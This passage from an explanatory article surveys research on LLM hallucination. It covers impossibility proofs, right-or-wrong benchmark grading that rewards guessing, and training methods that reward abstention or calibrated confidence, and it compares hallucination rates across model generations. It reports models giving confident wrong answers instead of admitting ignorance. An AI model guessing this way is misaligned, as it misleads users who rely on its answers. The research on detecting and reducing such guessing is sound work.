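
Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever $f(s)$ is something else. By that definition, Kalai and colleagues' program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would hallucinate on almost every question. But when Xu and colleagues discuss the practical implications, they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim there that any answer a model gives to a question from outside its training data is wrong in some "formal world", meaning under some truth function.

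This is a weak claim. The proof defines the correct answers based on the model's answers, whereas real facts do not depend on a model's output. A calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 3 is wrong in a formal world where the answer is 6, but nobody would call that a hallucination. Xu and colleagues apply their result to real facts by asserting that the formal world is part of the real world, which is the least convincing step in the paper.

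One possible defense is that users can ask an assistant to compute any function they can describe, including one it is bound to get wrong. For example, a user could ask a model to reply with something other than what it is about to reply, which neither the model nor a person could do.

The diagonal argument applies to any program that answers every question, including a spreadsheet or a search engine, and shows that it disagrees with some truth function. The argument also covers people if a program could in principle reproduce their answers, which is disputed. Xu and colleagues exempt LLMs that use databases and other tools, because these tools provide information about $f$ that was not in the training examples. But an LLM with a database is still a program, so it still disagrees with some truth function. The exemption makes sense only if the standard is getting the actual facts right, and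 the theorem does not show that an LLM without a database must fail by that standard either.

Xu and colleagues also prove that, for any set of computable functions that a program can list, some LLM can learn every function in the set without error from a finite number of examples. Their impossibility theorem therefore rules out a model that can learn everything, but not one that is always right within a large domain.

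Their experiments, run between December 2023 and May 2024, provide little evidence that the theory explains the errors of real models. They asked five LLMs to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each added letter, so a model with limited running time must eventually fail. But the two GPT-4 models listed every string of six letters and failed at seven, where the full list has only 128 strings and fits easily in their context windows. In another test, none of the five models could reliably return the fifth character of a string of 256 or more characters, a task that an LLM can learn perfectly according to the theory. The models failed well short of the theoretical limits, so something other than computability was responsible.

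### How often the errors occur

The diagonal argument shows that a model errs on infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't show how often anyone would enter one. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this distinction in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the negative result and strengthen it by constructing a single truth function on which every computable model errs, though no program could compute that function.

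An infinite set of questions can make up a tiny share of the queries a model receives. Suppose users ask question number $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, so half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users would get a wrong answer to only about one in a million queries.

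Suzuki and colleagues define the hallucination probability as the chance that a model's output is unacceptable when the input comes from a given distribution. They prove that one training method can push this probability as close to zero as desired, for any truth function and any distribution of inputs. The result has three conditions:

- The training answers must be correct, although it is essentially enough for the most common answer to each question to be correct.
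- The training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- There must be enough training examples. To know in advance how many are enough, one also needs a lower bound on the share of inputs that fall within each length.

The training method in the proof is rote memorisation. The program stores every training question with its answer and returns a blank for any new question. A blank counts as an error unless it happens to be an acceptable answer, so the result does not depend on giving credit for abstention.

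But memorisation needs enormous amounts of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible inputs of up to 20 characters, while LLMs train on trillions of tokens, about $10^{13}$. Suzuki and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the data any method needs grows exponentially with input length. If the truth function can be anything, the answers in the training data give no information about the rest. The researchers expect real models to need much less data because natural language has structure, but they deliberately leave that structure out of their theorem, so it doesn't show how much less.

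The reply succeeds against the way people have used the diagonal argument. Suzuki and colleagues mention an encyclopedia article and a journalist who cited such proofs as evidence of a fundamental limitation of LLMs. But the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate of almost zero, so if hallucinations are common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including how much computation it can use.

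The reply does not show that anyone could collect enough data to reach such a rate. The memorising program works because its training data contains nearly every question, so it does not help with facts that appear rarely or never in the training text. The guarantee also covers only typical inputs, so it does not protect against someone who searches for questions the model gets wrong.

### Four properties that conflict

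Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks at how a model combines what it knows into a single answer. The paper treats the parts of a network, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each competing to influence the reply. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
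- It does not express more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every component with relevant knowledge contributes.
- It is the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that when components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can guarantee all four properties. The conflict between the properties disappears when the components do not compete. Two further theorems measure a similar excess of confidence, one for components that output probabilities and one for a simplified transformer. In the transformer, the size of the excess depends on how one divides the network into components.

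The result has little bearing on falsehoods, because Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence and states that an overconfident answer may be true. In one of the paper's examples, a model has information that two countries were discussing a trade agreement, but not on how the talks ended. It could reply that the talks took place and that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz objects only that users may find this reply less satisfying than an invented outcome. The reply is truthful and uses all the information the model has, so a developer who wanted to prevent false statements would have no reason to reject it.

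### Validity and breadth

Another line of research studies whether a program can keep producing new statements without ever producing false ones. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a *language* as any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. An adversary secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, eventually revealing every one. After each string, the algorithm must produce one that it has not yet seen. It gets no feedback on whether its strings are valid. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the chosen language.

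Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list is infinite. Generating something new therefore does not always mean generating something false. Das and Srivastava's result concerns facts with no pattern, whereas here the candidate languages provide one. The algorithm may make many errors before it stops making them, and for an infinite list the theorem puts no limit on how long this takes.

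The algorithm achieves validity by restricting its output. Suppose the candidate languages are the set of all integers and every set made up of an integer and all the integers above it. If the adversary has revealed 5, 7 and 12, any number above 5 is safe, but 4 may or may not belong to the language. An algorithm that only produces numbers above the smallest it has seen will never be wrong. But if the language is the set of all integers, it will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers.

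*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines *breadth* as the ability to produce every unseen valid string, and shows that it usually conflicts with validity. In the integer example, the adversary begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the language started at 0. A generator with validity and breadth must eventually be able to produce exactly the unseen numbers above 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the generator settles on a language that starts at −1, then reveals −2, and so on. In the end the adversary has listed all the integers, and the generator has left out valid numbers infinitely many times.

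Their main theorem covers examples drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. It states that for most lists of candidate languages, no generator in a large class, which includes next-token predictors, can achieve both validity and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) removed the restriction to that class in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*. They proved that a generator can have exact breadth only when an algorithm could also identify the language the adversary had chosen, which is rarely possible. Letting the generator miss finitely many strings helps in some cases, but not even with the regular languages, which are far simpler than human ones.

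Both requirements are much stricter than anything a user would ask for. A useful assistant does not need to be able to produce every true statement, or even all but finitely many of them. In the setting with random examples, a generator also fails if it has even a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an invalid string, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of hallucination. Kalavasis and colleagues' definition of hallucination also excludes miscalculations and errors copied from the training data.

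Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that the trade-off disappears if the training data include *negative examples*, strings labelled as outside the language. In the integer example, a generator could assume that every integer is valid until it sees a counterexample. The trade-off therefore comes from learning from valid text alone, as in pretraining, and not from a limit of computation. They suggest that feedback in post-training can supply the missing negative examples.

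## Training a model to say it does not know

Post-training can supply the feedback on errors that pretraining lacks. This feedback discourages guessing only if it penalizes a wrong answer more than "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give the two the same score.

### Why guessing survives post-training

A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. An abstention therefore always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining is never the best reply on such a test, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. The argument also covers models that search the web, because a search sometimes fails to settle the question.

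In June 2025 they examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while the instructions allow a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

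On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini could therefore answer at least as many questions correctly, and its lower score on the first test was due to its abstentions.

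Adding another hallucination test would do little to discourage guessing, because the many tests that reward it would outweigh the new one. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One dedicated test can deal with that habit because a model can drop the word without losing points elsewhere, whereas it would lose points on nearly every other test if it stopped guessing.

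### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors, as India's JEE exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have done. Let $t$ be the confidence a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score for answering is

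$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model gains on average by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and loses when its confidence is below it. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which does not fit its formula, but the *Nature* version gives 3.) A penalty of 1/364 of a point would be enough to cancel the expected gain from guessing a birthday at random. Giving $t$ points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

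Penalizing errors is an old idea in testing, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. If the penalty is unstated, a model that answers more often wins under a low penalty and one that abstains more often wins under a high penalty, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, an ability they call *behavioral calibration*. Testers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

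In February 2026 they tested the idea by adding a simple safeguard to four leading models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows scores without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
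| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Kalai and colleagues report that the safeguard also helps when the stated penalty is zero, but that result means less because there they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Stating the penalty changed the models' behavior even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt did not mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question. Stating the penalty alone therefore did not make them cautious enough, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold.

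### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct way to train a model to say it does not know is to show it examples of that response. *R-Tuning* (2023) describes a method in which developers identify the questions in a training set that lie beyond the model's knowledge, then fine-tune the model to decline those questions and answer the others.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version and compared it with other kinds of training. For each training question, they sampled 256 replies from the model, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". The training questions came from CRAG, a factual benchmark, and they tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, when it had to answer from memory.

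| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released assistant | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning that includes "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, separate reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

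Fine-tuning the model only on correct answers made it worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained to give answers it does not know, it learns to make claims beyond its knowledge. This is a reason to be wary of trying to fix hallucination by training a model on more facts in post-training.

Adding "I don't know" to the fine-tuning examples cut wrong answers by about 20 percentage points, but it also cut right answers by 12. The model had learned to abstain, but it hadn't learned well enough when to do so. This loss can be avoided: when the same model received retrieved documents with each question, this kind of fine-tuning raised its average accuracy from 37.7% to 40.1%, though it cut wrong answers by only about 5 points.

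### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining

Wei and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' scoring gives the same values when the confidence threshold is 0.5.

The training uses an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Replies above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, −1 and −1, which average −0.25, so the abstention is above the average and becomes more likely. With two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is 0.25, and the abstention becomes less likely. Training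 therefore favors abstaining on a question when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones.

A right-or-wrong reward that gives −1 to every reply that is not correct cannot teach a model to abstain rather than state a falsehood, because both replies get the same reward. In the experiment, abstentions fell to almost zero under this reward. This result supports Kalai and colleagues' account more directly than their survey of benchmarks does, because it shows the incentive changing a model's behavior.

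With the separate reward for abstaining, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% of replies, while its right answers fell by only about one percentage point, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced errors. On CRAG with retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the abstention reward abstained on 84.5%, while the model trained on a right-or-wrong reward hallucinated on nearly all of them.

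The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A developer can therefore choose between fewer errors and more answers. Wei and colleagues preferred the reward of 0, which gave the largest gap between right and wrong answers. They also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts. This slightly lowered the average score, which they attribute to the model's knowledge changing during training while the list of questions stayed fixed.

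These results are strong evidence that the architecture does not force a model to guess, because it was the same before and after training and the change in reward made most of the difference. However, the results come from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answering short questions. A grader can easily sort short answers into right, wrong and abstaining, but an essay with 30 claims does not fit those categories.

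### Following a threshold in the prompt

A fixed penalty gives the model one level of caution for all users. A doctor and a quiz player would want different levels, so several groups have tried to train one model that follows any confidence threshold given in the prompt.

In an early attempt, Wu and colleagues trained a model using the $t/(1-t)$ penalty with random thresholds, but its error rate hardly changed with the threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk, and they trained a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training algorithm caused the problem.

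Standard GRPO divides each reply's distance from the group's average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This removes the effect of the threshold whenever a group contains only two different rewards. For example, in a group with three abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. That puts it 0.75 or 6.75 below the average, but dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 in both cases. When all the rewards are equal, there is nothing to learn from. He and colleagues found that few groups contained all three outcomes (correct answer, wrong answer and abstention), and that these groups became rarer as training went on.

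They therefore left out the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so questions with high thresholds dominate the training. To control this, they multiplied all the rewards for a given threshold $t$ by $(1-t)^b$. Scaling the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor does not change when answering is the better choice. They raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training, so the penalties were at full strength early on and smaller and steadier later.

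A 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on 30,000 questions did respond to the threshold stated in the prompt. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased its abstentions from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, it responded to changes as small as 0.01, and raising the threshold eliminated wrong answers much faster than right ones. When the researchers put the division back, the model again behaved the same at every threshold.

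The training hardly reduced the model's ability to answer questions. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward. A single model also learned to follow many different thresholds after He and colleagues changed the training algorithm and the scale of the rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues' argument about limited capacity implied that no change in training would make this possible.

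### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure from weather forecasting. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

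To see why honesty pays, suppose the answer is right with probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then $p^2$, which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. The model therefore has no reason to give a bad answer just so that it can correctly state a low chance of being right.

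Not every scoring rule preserves the incentive to be correct. If the reward used the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, as cross-entropy loss does, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right would receive −0.31 on average. It could receive zero by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scoring rules, such as the Brier score, preserve the incentive.

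They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks about facts spread over several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. On mathematics, the new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

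A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model whose answers are all wrong has no calibration error if it gives each one a confidence of 0%. A user who ignores the confidence is no better off, but software can use it to hide answers that fall below a threshold. A comparison by He and colleagues on a 30-billion-parameter model found that this had about the same error rate as training the model to abstain, when both methods answered the same share of questions. Abstention training, their own method, could make the model more cautious. It also allowed finer control, because the other model gave its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

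### Signals of what a model knows

All these methods require the model to have some information about whether its answer is right. The best-known evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts seem to show that post-training harms calibration.

Damani and colleagues found that their base model was already badly calibrated when asked to state its confidence in words, with an error of 0.53 on HotpotQA. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the error to 0.37 and made the model much more accurate on that dataset, but raised the error on six other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. The GPT-4 charts show the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters A to D, rather than the confidence it stated in words. They also describe a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence about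 current assistants.

A poorly calibrated model can still have information about which of its answers are right. Damani and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its answers after ordinary reinforcement learning. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations did much worse, at 55%. The token probabilities were far too high overall, because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then copies it out.

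A model can also assess its own answers. Researchers show it a question with a proposed answer and compare the scores it gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. They call the resulting probability that the answer is correct P(True). In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) corrected these probabilities using 500 questions with known answers, and released an answer only if its corrected probability exceeded a threshold. They then trained a copy of the same model, Qwen3-14B, as a separate checker, using 8,000 of the original model's answers marked right or wrong.

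On TriviaQA trivia questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained checker released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for the simple filter. Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the checker and 23.0% with the filter. The filter had therefore missed information that the checker learned to use. The automatic grader marked answers by exact wording and could reject correct ones, but a partial human check supported the result.

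Terven and colleagues also tried to train the answering model with reinforcement learning and found no consistent gain. They used only 504 questions per run and a single small machine, so their result is only weak evidence against the much larger experiments of Wei and He. But it suggests that a developer with a small budget may do better to train a checker instead.

### Questions unlike the training data

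A model that learns to abstain well on one kind of question may not do so on others. *R-Tuning* describes the ability to refuse as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks and improves when training covers several of them. But when Wei and colleagues trained their version of the method on one factual dataset, it transferred badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model said "I don't know" 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training. Their reinforcement learning method transferred much better, with 84.6% right and 2.7% abstentions.

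Training a model to say it does not know is harder for obscure facts. He and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics and HotpotQA, and it met the stated thresholds almost perfectly when they pooled all the test questions. On SimpleQA, however, where it knew about 8% of the answers, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 0.37 on average. A model trained with a right-or-wrong reward had almost the same shortfall. They explain that errors on SimpleQA mostly come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can solve from those it can't. But "I don't know" is meant for missing knowledge, and a model that recognized what it was missing would have declined nearly all of the questions.

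The training helped somewhat, since the model answered fewer of these questions. He and colleagues also computed a score that gives zero for abstaining, and on SimpleQA it improved from −0.31 to −0.13. The score was still negative, so the model would have done better by never answering. Terven and colleagues found the same with their checker when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. When answering from memory, Wei and colleagues' best model also gave more wrong answers than right ones on MuSiQue, the hardest of their four question sets.

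When a model learns to state its confidence accurately on one dataset, the improvement partly carries over to others. After training on HotpotQA with Damani and colleagues' reward, the calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on other datasets, where ordinary reinforcement learning gave 0.46. When they added a short round of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training on mathematics, calibration on other subjects improved further, but accuracy on those subjects dropped significantly.

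These experiments do not show that the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the models were small and the training data covered only one or two kinds of question. The training set used by He and colleagues may have been especially poor preparation for SimpleQA, since mathematics and questions about supplied paragraphs give a model little practice in recognising when it cannot recall a fact. A decisive test would train a large model to abstain on many subjects and then test it on others. For now, the evidence fits a practical limit better than an architectural one, but it does not rule out that models will always recognise what they do not know less reliably on unfamiliar subjects.

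### Adoption in 2026

Laboratories have begun to use scores that penalize errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. Kalai and colleagues, who cite this score, consider it better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every use, since a wrong load limit for an elevator does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not specify by how much.

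Researchers who train models have also taken up the idea, as He and Terven did by including thresholds in the prompt. It is less clear whether the main leaderboards have changed. The *Nature* version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, published in April 2026, still describes most popular evaluations as favoring guesses, but its survey of them dates from the previous summer.

Wei and colleagues' results show how a developer could be at a disadvantage if it trains its model to abstain before others do. Their Llama model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 36.7% of questions right, and the one that had learned to abstain got 31.0%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put the first model almost six points ahead, even though it gave three times as many wrong answers.

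## How hallucination rates have changed between model generations

Testers divide the number of wrong answers by different totals, so one set of replies can produce very different hallucination rates. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini's *accuracy*, the share of all questions answered correctly, was about 5 percentage points lower than the older o4-mini's. Its *error rate*, the share of all questions answered wrongly, was 56 points lower. Some testers divide the wrong answers by only the number of questions the model did not get right, which gives 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini.

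The choice of questions matters at least as much. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) mention in *HalluHard* that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 models fell to about 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own, much harder test, models from the same family had hallucination rates between 65% and 85%. A rate therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same test.

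### Short questions answered from memory

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put 6,000 questions to 36 models in *AA-Omniscience*. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software, and the researchers tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models had no web search or other tools. The researchers prompted them to answer only if they were confident and told them that it was better to abstain than to be wrong.

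A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. The hallucination rate is

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{partly correct} + \text{wrong} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Jackson and colleagues' main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues recommend this scoring for a confidence threshold of 0.5. The prompt contains at least a hint of the penalty.

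The table gives results from the launch in November 2025. The rate for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The two middle columns are calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
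| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |

GPT-5 answered as many questions correctly as Grok 4 but gave more wrong answers, even though the models were told to abstain when unsure. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. These figures are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that only an expert could answer.

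A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A network that small can't store many expert facts, so it must have declined nearly every question. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a main score of 0, which would have put it fourth when the benchmark launched. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider it rare, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

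The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly, and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is the 30 wrong answers divided by the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model declined and still gives 30 wrong answers, the rate rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%.

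Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, got 67% of the 6,000 questions right and had a main score of 43, which means that it got 24% wrong. It gave fewer wrong answers than the older Claude Opus 4.1, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one than to admit that it didn't know. Its hallucination rate works out at about 73%, compared with 48% for Opus 4.1.

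### Knowing more and guessing less

Comparing two Google models released a few months apart nearly isolates a change in guessing from a change in knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured the new model's accuracy at 53% and called it comparable to its predecessor's. A month later, its leaderboard listed accuracy as 56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one.

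With those accuracies, wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to about 23%. Gemini 3 Pro gave a right or wrong answer to about 95% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 78%. If the newer model had withheld answers at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. It fell only one point, so nearly all the answers the model withheld would have been wrong.

This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro made its excess errors by guessing when it could have abstained. Wei and colleagues had produced the same pattern in a small Llama model by rewarding it for abstaining, but Gemini is a leading commercial model. The scores don't show what Google changed, and the newer model may have learned some facts while becoming too cautious about others. Still, a drop this large within a few months is hard to reconcile with the view that large language models inevitably guess this often.

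The previous Google update had a different effect. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that errors fell by 35% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on the part of its own FACTS benchmark that tests facts stored in the model. But the newer model was hardly more likely to decline to answer instead of guessing when it lacked a fact. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, it described Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate as more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which puts it at around 80% or higher. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 88%. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

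### The latest scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version of the test with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that it removed saturated questions, which no longer separate the models, and that most models now have lower main scores even though they are no worse. Scores from the new version therefore can't be compared directly with those from the original.

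The change of questions should affect the hallucination rate less than the main score. The rate excludes correct answers, so removing a question that a model answered correctly does not change that model's rate. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out to about 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one. This is only one model, but it suggests that the change of questions alone would not lower the rate by several tens of points.

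The table shows the best result on each measure at four points in time. The April row comes from the leaderboard as Artificial Analysis published it that month.

| Date | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
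| November 2026, new version | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Both columns improved a great deal within a year, but no model leads in both. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%, but is not among the top three on the main score. Its score is therefore at most 46, the score of the third-place model, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. It may have the knowledge to answer more of them but abstain when its confidence is low, or it may have less knowledge than Fable 5.1.

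Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, has a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest main score, 54. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, compared with 68% and 22% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for a user who can spot errors without effort. Carbon is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

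Carbon is the best evidence so far that a model can have broad knowledge and still rarely guess wrong. At the launch, the only models with low rates had relatively little knowledge or declined a third of the questions. Carbon still gives neither a fully correct nor a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions, and all these scores come from models prompted to be cautious. Users seldom prompt for caution, so the same models may guess more in everyday use.

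Artificial Analysis has also begun to count hallucination in its Intelligence Index, a leaderboard that ranks models on overall ability. The current version gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate, an extra guess raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 59% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues had asked for this kind of change to main leaderboards, though it is still a small part of one index.

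### Newer models that hallucinated more

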